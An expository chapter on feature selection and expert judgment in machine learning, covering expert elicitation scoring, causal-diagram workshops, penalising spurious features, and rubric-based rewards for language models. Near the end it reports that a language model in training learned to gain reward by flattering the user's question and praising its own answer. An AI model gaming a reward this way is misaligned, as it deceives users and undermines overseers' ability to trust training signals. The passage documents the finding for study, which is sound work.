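The engineer could delete the district as well, and then the next proxy, but many proxies also carry legitimate information. For example, where someone lives might affect whether they can get to court or a clinic. The hospital software that predicted cost had no race variable, and deleting more inputs would not have corrected its target. A biased target can even make a harmless input harmful. If people who live far from a hospital see doctors less often but are just as ill, a model that predicts cost will give them lower scores because of distance, but a model that predicts illness would not.

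Deleting a sensitive feature such as race can also hurt the people the deletion is meant to protect. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied the ten-year risk of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor, but Black participants were less likely to report one and more likely to say they did not know. Among white participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of getting the disease. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98, so the answer did not help predict the disease.

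A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. It therefore underestimated Black participants' risk, because it lowered its estimate too much when they reported no family history. When Zink and colleagues let the model adjust that weight by race, the share of Black people in the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, fewer Black people would be screened if race were removed.

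The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a person who got cancer above one who did not, and adding race raised it only from 60.6% to 61.3%. An engineer who saw only that number might conclude that race didn't matter and delete it, without noticing how many people would move from one half of the ranking to the other.

Race can be useful to the model without causing cancer, because it indicates how far to trust a patient's answer about family history. It would be less useful if everyone's family history were equally well known. Zink and colleagues also warn that a race term won't necessarily help when the target is biased. The hospital software already predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so giving it their race would have done little to find the sicker ones.

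Some conflicts remain whichever features a model uses. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (2025) examined who qualifies for lung cancer screening in the US. If everyone with the same expected benefit gets the same decision, screening will reach a larger share of the people who could benefit in some racial groups than in others. Equalising those shares requires thresholds that differ by group, so two people with the same expected benefit could get different decisions.

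## Asking experts in ways that improve their answers

In most of the studies described so far, researchers asked people a question once and accepted the answer. Risk analysts often need numbers that nobody can measure yet, such as how much a melting ice sheet will raise sea levels, so they have developed more careful procedures known as expert elicitation. They word each question so that a measurement could in principle settle it, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and usually collect each expert's answer before the other experts can influence it.

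### Testing the experts first

Cooke's method, developed by Roger Cooke and colleagues in the 1980s, also tests the experts. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer questions from their own field for which the analyst already knows the answers or will soon learn them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a US study of food poisoning. Inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella in 2016, and 48 experts estimated how many were positive. The answer was 200. Analysts don't expect experts to know such numbers, but they expect the ranges experts give to contain the true values about as often as the experts claim.

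For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value, and a 5% chance of being above the high value. The range from low to high should therefore contain the truth 90% of the time. Suppose Expert A's ranges contain only 9 of 20 true values, while Expert B's contain 17.

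| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The analyst measures how far each expert's counts (n) are from the expected counts (e):

D = 2 × Σ n × ln(n / e)

Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the calibration score is the probability of getting a D at least as large as the expert's by chance if the expert's stated probabilities were right. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert A's D of 25.2 gives a calibration score of about 0.000014, and Expert B's D of 0.89 gives a score of 0.83.

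Expert B could have achieved this by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here p is the probability the expert gives to each of the four intervals (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and r is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. For questions about percentages, Expert A, who typically answers 40, 50 and 60, has an information score of 1.15, while Expert B, who typically answers 20, 50 and 80, has a score of 0.23.

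An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is about 0.000016 for Expert A and 0.19 for Expert B. Expert A's confident answers therefore get almost no weight. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, as Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

The last step is to average the experts' probabilities using these weights. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier but can produce a range where no expert thinks the truth lies. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. In the Salmonella example, the average of the experts' middle values was 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights.

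About three quarters of the 530 experts that Cooke and colleagues reviewed did badly on the test, with calibration scores below 0.05. Above 0.05, the score is too crude to rank people. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give the same ranges for ten questions, but one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. The second expert scores lower because four of their middle values are exactly right, and the method counts each of those as falling in the lower half of the range.

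### Does weighting by performance help?

Analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they check the method on test questions they didn't use to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies with 580 test questions, setting the weights with 80% of each study's questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

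That result uses the method's own measure of success, the product of calibration and information. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights scored higher overall because they produced much narrower ranges, so someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises might prefer equal weights.

Asking experts for ranges seems to matter more than weighting the experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of their equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining full distributions, which, unlike performance weighting, requires no test questions. The comparison also favoured performance weights,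 because the same questions were used to set the weights and measure the errors.

Robert Clemen raised doubts about the method after removing one test question at a time and predicting it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this check is biased against performance weights. They imagine a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often, and two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

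The reply is sound, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Seven experts got all the weight with some sets and none with others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

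The differences between experts are not just luck, however. For each of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, when luck alone would predict two or three.

All this evidence concerns estimates of quantities, and experts who estimate quantities well may not be good at judging which features matter. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. An engineer who wants to weight specialists' opinions about features should therefore test the specialists on features whose relevance somebody has already measured.

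### Letting the experts talk

Other procedures rely more on discussion. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first make private judgments, then discuss them and agree on a single distribution. O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, teaches an approach in which the group describes what a "rational impartial observer" might believe after hearing all the experts, so they don't have to share one opinion. The blog Healthcare Economist reports O'Hagan's advice to use four to eight experts who don't naturally defer to one another.

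IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes how experts give private estimates, compare them with the others', and revise them privately after a discussion led by a facilitator. The analyst then combines the revised estimates with a formula, so the group never has to agree and a forceful member has less power over the result. In either procedure, discussion can clear up a misread question, but it can also spread a mistake, and SHELF has no test questions that would reveal one.

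### Drawing a causal diagram in a workshop

The same ideas can help experts say which variables affect which. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, held an online workshop to draw causal diagrams for online consultations, in which patients in England write to their family doctor's practice instead of visiting or phoning. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, a nurse, researchers, health service managers and people from industry. The procedure had four phases:

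1. In brainstorming, small groups listed the possible effects of online consultations and the factors that influence who uses them.
2. In refinement, each group chose one outcome, such as use of hospital services, looked for missing common causes and considered which arrows to remove.
3. In exposition, participants commented on a diagram that the research team had drawn from published studies.
4. In reconciliation, the team merged the diagrams and sent the result back for comment.

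Participants were supposed to start with every possible arrow and justify each removal, because omitting an arrow rules out any direct effect, which is a stronger claim than drawing one and leaving the effect's size open. But two and a half hours was too short. The groups spent most of the refinement phase looking for confounders, so the research team had to finish the arrows, and the exposition phase took place by email.

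The final diagram for hospital use had 15 confounders. The participants and the research team had both named seven of them, including age, income and health. Only the team had named another six, such as the patient's sex and the waiting time for an ordinary appointment. Only the participants had named the other two, the patient's command of English and digital literacy, which could plausibly affect both who writes to a doctor online and who ends up in hospital. A diagram drawn only from published research would have lacked these two. The counts don't show which group knew more, because the team had searched five databases while the participants had half an hour.

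In *Building causal models in pain research*, De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to ask how mental skills such as planning affect chronic pain. They held separate workshops for eight researchers and seven people with chronic pain so that everyone would feel free to speak. The researchers began with all the arrows consistent with the order of events and kept any they were unsure about. The people with pain ran out of time to put their factors in order, so the facilitators did it for them.

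Neither team tested whether its diagram gives correct estimates, although researchers ran this kind of test with the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project. Merging all the lists reduces the risk of missing a confounder, but it also keeps any variable that one group wrongly labelled a confounder.

### Expert opinion as a starting point

Modellers can also treat an expert's opinion as a prior, a provisional estimate that they revise using data. Suppose experts put the weight of a variable at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, and a small first batch of data puts it at 0.1, with a standard error of 0.4. Each estimate counts in proportion to one divided by its squared standard error, so the combined estimate is 0.42. If more data leave the second estimate at 0.1 but reduce its standard error to 0.1, the combined estimate falls to 0.18. The expert's opinion therefore has the most influence,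 helpful or harmful, when data are scarce.

Two experiments asked people which features were relevant to a prediction when there were many features and few cases. In 2017, Luana Micallef and colleagues asked people who knew a research field which features would help predict how often its papers were cited. In 2018, Iiris Sundin and colleagues used experts' opinions on genetic measurements to predict, among other things, how cancer cells would respond to drugs. The judgments improved the predictions in both experiments. Both teams also used software that chose which features to ask about next, so the experts did not have to judge them all.

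Even when data are scarce, experts can improve a model only if they know something that the data don't already show. The Fragile Families models had several times as many variables as families, yet experts' votes on which variables mattered did not clearly improve them.

Coffey, West and colleagues tested priors from survey managers in *What Do You Think?* (2020). In a large US survey about family life, interviewers visit households repeatedly, and the managers want to predict which will respond at the next attempt. The researchers sent experienced managers a questionnaire about response rates for different kinds of household and turned the answers into priors for a model. An earlier analysis had already selected the variables, so the study tested only how the managers weighted them.

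The managers' priors modestly improved predictions in the middle and late parts of data collection, compared with using only the current round's data. They generally did no better than priors based on earlier rounds of the same survey, so they would be most useful for a new survey. Surprisingly, the gains did not come at the start, when data were scarcest. One possible reason is that the early data were also unrepresentative, because households that respond early may differ from those that respond late.

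The managers might have done better with a more careful procedure. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending experts a questionnaire to measure uncertainty, and Coffey and colleagues saw ways to improve their own questionnaire. All three experiments concern prediction, so they don't show whether experts can identify causes.

### Allowing for experts' mistakes

Some algorithms combine data with causal judgments from experts who are sometimes wrong. One approach is to ask experts only for the order of causes, which the participants in *Causal Order* mostly knew even when they confused direct and indirect effects.

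Vashishtha and colleagues also changed the question, asking experts to arrange three variables at a time without a loop. Each pair appeared in several triplets, and the majority answer decided its direction. The 15 participants had produced loops on two of four small networks when judging pairs, but produced none with triplets. Their average number of wrong arrows fell from 4.7 to 1.7 on a five-variable network about earthquakes, but only from 11.7 to 11.3 on a seven-variable network about respiratory disease. The researchers broke ties by consulting a source with the correct answers, so these results are an upper limit on the participants' performance.

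Adding the participants' order to an algorithm that infers diagrams from data usually helped, especially with small samples, but it could also make the results worse. For the respiratory network, one algorithm given 10,000 cases produced an order that contradicted two true arrows without the participants' order and three with it.

Another approach is to learn when an expert is reliable. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, started with pairs of variables in which the cause was already known. They picked out the pairs on which an expert and a statistical algorithm disagreed, then trained a classifier to predict from a description of the data whether the expert or the algorithm was right. For a new pair, the classifier's prediction determines which answer to use.

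Clivio and colleagues tested this on artificial experts and language models, not people. One artificial expert was right 95% of the time in biology, economics and physics, but only 5% of the time in medicine and climate science. It was 54% accurate overall and one algorithm was 65% accurate, but combining the two raised accuracy to 87%. The gain was much smaller with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was right 75% of the time alone and 75% to 80% in combination, depending on the algorithm. The artificial expert was unusually easy to correct because nearly all its mistakes were in two fields. A real specialist's weak spots are probably harder to find, especially from the few dozen disagreements, at most, that the study had for training.

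In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) run eight algorithms on the same data and consult an expert only when the algorithms disagree. If most of the algorithms find a link between two variables, the method accepts it, and if only a minority do, it asks the expert whether to reject it. It also asks the expert about the direction of a link when the algorithms disagree on it. The expert can't add links that no algorithm found, because they expect both people and language models to confuse correlation with causation. They trust experts more to judge which of two linked variables is the cause.

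Their expert was simulated too, and answered 70% of questions about whether a link exists correctly and 90% of those about its direction. Asking it more questions did not always help:

| Questions allowed | Share of true arrows found | Share of drawn arrows that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One for every four variables | 40% | 84% |
| One per variable | 50% | 77% |
| Two per variable | 56% | 66% |
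| No limit | 59% | 61% |

The simulated expert's mistakes were random, whereas real experts tend to repeat their mistakes, and their colleagues tend to make the same ones. Clivio and colleagues make a similar point about methods that assume an expert's errors are independent. An algorithm that handles random mistakes well could still accept an error shared by a whole profession, such as the one that led cardiologists to suppress extra heartbeats.

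### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Language models are attractive substitutes for experts in these procedures because they are inexpensive and can answer many questions, but they also need careful questioning. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a 20-variable medical network one pair at a time, its answers contained more than 10,000 loops. When they instead asked the older GPT-3.5 about three variables at a time, used GPT-4 to settle ties, and had an algorithm delete any remaining loops, the resulting order contradicted only one true arrow. Tench and Demeester report that language models did about as well as their simulated expert on some of the same networks.

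These scores probably overstate what the models can infer without memorised answers. Clivio and colleagues note that language models have memorised the pairs in their benchmark, which are available online. To reduce this problem, Vashishtha and colleagues added less familiar networks, including one about Alzheimer's disease and one about COVID-19. But experts had drawn those networks too, so a high score still shows only agreement with experts.

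This matters most when the published view is wrong. A language model trained on the psychiatric research of 2010 would probably have named the serotonin transporter gene as a cause of depression, since that claim appeared in many papers. Asking several models, or a model and a specialist, would not have helped much, because they would all have learned from the same papers.

Vivalt's forecasting test avoided this problem by using results too recent for the models to have learned. Hanea and Nane recommend the same kind of question for human experts, ideally one from the expert's own field whose answer will appear shortly after the session, such as a figure in next month's official report.

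## Telling a learning algorithm which features to use

People can give a learning algorithm their beliefs about which features matter in the form of a prior, as the survey managers did with their estimates of response rates. The table lists five other ways to convey such beliefs.

| What the person does | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| Deletes an input | Trains without it |
| Labels words as causal or spurious | Keeps the weights of the spurious words small |
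| Highlights the evidence in an example | Avoids relying on the rest of the example |
| Edits an example until its label changes | Trains on both versions |
| Writes criteria for a good answer | Earns a reward for answers that meet them |

Deleting an input is the simplest, but other features can take its place, as the district did for the group label in the bank example. Highlighting is more precise, because a person can mark a feature as irrelevant in one case and leave it alone in another. In 2017, Andrew Ross and colleagues turned such marks into a penalty. Their algorithm chooses the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

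loss = −Σₙ log pₙ(correct answer) + λ₁ × Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × gₙd)² + λ₂ × Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary prediction error over all cases n. In the second, Aₙd is 1 if a person marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The slope gₙd measures how sensitive the model is to that feature. It is the derivative of the summed log probabilities of all possible answers with respect to the feature. λ₁ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The last term discourages large parameters θ.

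Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of lung disease, and its log odds rise by 2 for each unit of finger staining. Then g is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9), or −1.6. If a doctor has marked staining as irrelevant, the loss increases by λ₁g², or 2.56λ₁. The model can avoid this penalty by ignoring stains.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test images, while a network trained with the penalty did about as well as if there had been no patch. But the researchers had added the patch themselves, so they knew what to mark. For cases where nobody knows which features to mark, they proposed training a series of models, penalising each for using the features that earlier ones relied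 on, and letting an expert choose among them.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, a network gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

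A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors on the project said, when asked, that this pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so they usually sent these patients straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked.

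Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die at home but only 5% do in intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would give asthma patients a 5% risk, lower than the 10% for other patients. If the hospital sent asthma patients home because of that prediction, their risk would rise to 20%. Asthma raises the risk directly but lowers it through the care it prompts, and the hospital wanted the model to help decide who got that care.

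This is a clear success for human causal judgment. The doctors knew how the data had come about, which the data did not show. Their explanation fits what hospitals do, though no experiment withheld intensive care to confirm it. They also had an easier task than most of the experts in earlier studies, because they had to explain a pattern they could already see instead of predicting one. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks because nobody could see what other patterns of this kind they had learned.

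There probably were others. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to 14,199 patients from the same project. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each one:

log odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843 on the same pairwise measure). It learned the asthma pattern again, and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect also reflect earlier or more aggressive care.

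A doctor can remove the asthma curve without retraining the model. Retraining without asthma would be less safe, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing. A doctor could also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but would have to guess by how much, since the records contain few asthma patients who went without treatment. Doctors' knowledge seems less useful for details of this kind. When experts divided age and the other continuous measurements into ranges by hand, the model's score fell by about 0.01.

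Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under current care. Surprising patterns can also be valid, so a supervisor who deleted every odd-looking feature would lose some good ones. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of the word "problems", which predicts a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems.

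### Labelling the words in film reviews

In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) had two students label words for a program that judges whether a film review is positive. The researchers first trained an ordinary model and picked the words with the largest weights. The students were asked to judge whether replacing each word would probably change the review's label. They labelled 65 of the words as causal, such as "boring", and 166 as spurious, such as "Spielberg". After a round of training to settle disagreements, the students gave the same label about 96% of the time across the study's datasets.

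Wang and colleagues then gave each group of words its own penalty, much as the Fragile Families team did with its votes:

loss = prediction error + (λc / |C|) × Σ w² over causal words + (λs / |S|) × Σ w² over spurious words + (λr / |R|) × Σ w² over the remaining words

Here w is a word's weight, and |C|, |S| and |R| are the numbers of words in the three groups. The researchers tested the models on ordinary reviews and on copies that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. They did the same with reviews of Kindle books. The table shows the percentage of reviews each model classified correctly.

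| | Films, ordinary | Films, edited | Books, ordinary | Books, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.5 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
| Spurious words removed | 83.5 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 51.0 |
| Spurious words penalised | 83.6 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 54.5 |
| All words penalised except causal ones | 82.1 | 65.8 | 84.3 | 55.7 |
| The same, with causal words from the whole vocabulary | 84.3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 64.1 |
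| Edited copies added to the training data | 81.8 | 86.9 | 75.2 | 72.0 |

The students' labels made little difference on ordinary reviews but helped a good deal on the edited ones. The gains from labelling were largest when the students searched the whole vocabulary for causal words (362 for films and 293 for books), so telling the algorithm which words to use helped more than telling it which to avoid.

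These results are better than those of the social scientists who chose variables for the Fragile Families models, but the task was much easier. A review is positive because readers take it that way, and the students are readers, so they know fairly directly which words make it positive. The test also favoured them because other people made the edited reviews by changing the words they thought carried the sentiment, so a model that relies on such words should do well. The experiment doesn't show how much the students' labels would help with a shift that nobody designed, such as a change in slang.

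The same method can reduce reliance on a sensitive feature. In data on law school admissions, the ordinary model correctly predicted admission for admitted men and admitted women at rates that differed by 10.2 percentage points. Penalising the use of gender cut the gap to 2.3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged (79.5% against 79.6%). The data had only seven features, though, so gender had few proxies.

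### Choosing features while watching the score

People can also adjust a model one feature at a time while software reports how each change affects the model's accuracy. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 people who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each received a model trained on 400 film reviews and went through 56 of its most informative words, deciding whether to keep or delete each one. For each word, they saw ten examples of its use and the model's score on 100 other reviews with and without the word.

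The score was F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the positive reviews and is usually right when it calls a review positive. On the 100 reviews, the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that played no part in the choices, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, which could easily be due to chance. So the participants thought they were improving the model, but they were mostly fitting it to those 100 reviews.

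How strongly a word expresses sentiment influenced the participants' decisions about three times as much as the reported change in F1, and 100 crowd workers in a companion study behaved similarly. But deleting a weak word does little good when the algorithm can already give it a small weight. The participants could also remove at most 56 of about 6,460 features. Because the features included two- and three-word phrases, deleting a word left the phrases that contained it.

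Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 such sessions with different data, algorithms and ways of choosing features. On average, the choices didn't help. They helped slightly with 500 examples and hurt slightly with 5,000. This agrees with the evidence on expert priors, which have the most influence when data are scarce. All these tests used data from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't show whether the choices would have helped after a distribution shift.

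Showing people the training data can also make the algorithm count the same coincidence twice. If a word happens to be common in the positive reviews of a small sample, a user who sees that may report that the word is relevant, and the algorithm then learns the coincidence from both the data and the user's answer. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, tried to correct for this by estimating how much of each answer came from the displayed data rather than the user's own knowledge. In a study with 48 participants, the correction improved predictions of sentiment.

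### What editors leave unchanged

In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues published about 2,500 film reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the sentiment. The editors didn't need to list the relevant features, because their changes revealed them. The unchanged text appears with both labels, so a model trained on both versions can't use that text alone to predict the label.

Suppose the name "Spielberg" appears in 30 of 100 positive reviews and 10 of 100 negative ones. Editors then make a copy of every review, reversing its sentiment but keeping the name. With the copies added, 40 of the 200 positive reviews contain the name (30 originals and 10 copies), and so do 40 of the 200 negative ones (10 originals and 30 copies). The name is now equally common in both groups, so it no longer helps a model predict a review's sentiment.

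The same arithmetic can make a useful word look irrelevant. If "gripping" appears in 60 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and editors reverse every review by changing other words, the original and edited reviews together will have "gripping" in 70 positive reviews and 70 negative ones. The model learns to ignore the word, although it helps make a review positive. Nitish Joshi and He He found this problem in 2022 in two collections of crowd-edited text. The features that editors changed were good, but training on the edits could keep models from learning other good features. Models also did worse on kinds of edits that were missing from their training data.

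Edits can strengthen a spurious link too. Joshi and He studied a task called natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Editors can easily turn an implied sentence into a contradiction by adding "not". If many of them do that, the training data links "not" to contradiction even more strongly.

Telling the algorithm to ignore "not" would be a mistake, however. Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to quantify their distinction between necessary and irrelevant features. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. The film title "Titanic" usually scores about zero on both, because a favourable review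 stays favourable if the film is a different one. In many sentences "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency.

The model should therefore ignore "Titanic" but learn to combine "not" with its context. Even "Titanic" can matter, as in a sentence that says another film is on a similar level.

The difference also complicates testing. A researcher can test whether a model relies on "Titanic" by swapping the title and checking that the answer stays the same. Removing "not" should often change the answer, so the researcher has to keep the word and vary its surroundings instead. A similar problem arises with sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first doesn't imply the second. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, classified 94% of such pairs correctly in one test set but only 56% in another with more unusual grammar.

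### Bird feeders and follicles

With images, people usually judge features that a network has already learned. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowd workers to judge 1,160 such features, five for each of 232 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each feature, workers saw the five images that activated it most, with the relevant area highlighted, and said whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and a majority called it spurious in 160 cases.

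Ordinary image classifiers relied on many of the features that the workers rejected. For photographs of drakes, adding noise to the areas around the bird lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to the bird lowered it by less than 5%. The workers' judgments are probably reliable, because deciding whether something is part of a duck requires no causal knowledge beyond the meaning of the word "duck".

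But workers can only judge what someone shows them. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that several networks classified pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds even when there was no bird. About 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder. The workers in the earlier study had not flagged it, because the five hummingbird features they saw were rather similar and did not include the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues chose more varied features, and two people agreed that 322 of them were spurious.

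They then cancelled the contribution of those features inside one network. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. It became better at telling real examples of an object from pictures with only the spurious feature, and its score on the pairwise measure rose from 0.63 to 0.76.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of feedback. Their software alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher says whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, they add the altered image to the training data with its original label.

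One experiment compared four teachers on artificial images of a square, where the square's brightness determined the class and the background's brightness was correlated with the class. The best teacher was an "oracle", a model trained on data without this spurious correlation. A human teacher also improved the classifier, as did a program that knew where the square was. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. The comparison shows that the feedback has to be right, but it is weak evidence about human judgment on harder tasks, because anyone can see whether a square has become brighter.

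They also tested a more realistic task, classifying rat ovarian follicles into two stages that biologists distinguish by the layers of cells around the egg. Later follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone would correctly classify 82% of a set of 1,507 images. The classifier learned to rely on size, and nobody could correct this by highlighting pixels, since size isn't located in any one part of the image. Counterexamples raised the classifier's average accuracy across the four combinations of size and stage from 65.9% to 83.9%. That test appears to have used an oracle too, so it doesn't show how well a biologist would have done.

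### Features that people cannot see

Some predictive features are invisible to people, so nobody can label, highlight or edit them. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed how much information such features can carry. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". They then labelled each altered photograph with the classifier's new answer, so the resulting training set looked mislabelled to people.

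A new classifier trained only on these pictures correctly identified 63% of unaltered test photographs in a ten-class task, where guessing would get 10%. A classifier trained on the normal data got 95%. The invisible patterns must therefore be predictive, and not just flaws in one network, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

Medical images also contain hidden information. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do by looking. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the pairwise measure, including on images from other hospitals. Body mass index and the distribution of diseases did not explain the result, and the networks could still predict race after the researchers severely degraded the images.

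A hospital that deletes race from its records therefore can't assume that a model won't infer it from X-rays, and a radiologist can't highlight the pixels responsible. Singla and Feizi warn that their own method might miss signals such as race or gender, because these aren't confined to one part of an image. Rejecting every feature people can't see would also be a mistake, because the network that predicted knee pain better than radiologists' grades used information in the X-ray that the researchers could not name. Both X-ray studies measured prediction, so neither shows whether the hidden features cause anything.

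### Criteria for reward models

Developers of language models also have to convey which features make an answer good. Often they ask people to choose the better of two answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody states which features matter, so the reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers, whether or not length makes an answer better.

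The alternative is to write the criteria down. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test in which 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging answers to 5,000 conversations about health. There are 48,562 different criteria, and each adds or subtracts points. The same year, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used lists of criteria as a reward for training. One version of their reward is a weighted average:

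reward = Σ (wⱼ × cⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if another language model judges that the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. If telling the patient to call an ambulance has a weight of 10 and two other criteria each have a weight of 5, an answer that meets the first criterion and one of the others earns 0.75.

Training on scores from a judging model worked better when the judge was given criteria than when it gave an overall rating without them. It worked best when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, instead of checking each item and adding up the results, possibly because the judge could then consider qualities missing from the list. This differs from Dawes's advice to leave the adding to a formula. A language model wrote most of the criteria from reference answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about criteria written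 by people.

Written criteria have the same weakness as edited reviews, since they cover only what the writer thought of. Training makes this worse, because the language model tries many answers and learns whatever earns points. Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with more than 10,000 sets of criteria from people, language models or both. In early runs, the model learned to gain points by complimenting the user's question and praising its own answer. The researchers added criteria that penalised this behaviour, but only after they had seen it.

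### Automated tests for shortcuts

Software can now look for shortcuts that people did not think of. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read training examples and propose surface patterns, such as a "never" in the second sentence. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, so a computer can check it on every example. Statistical tests then filter for patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.

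A model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. To test whether a classifier uses a particular one, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model edit examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. Because this is an experiment on the classifier, it gives causal evidence about what the classifier relies on.

In natural language inference data, the software selected ten patterns, including shortcuts that researchers had already found by hand. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and a smaller version of RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten, so someone who looked only at the data would have expected both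 models to use it.

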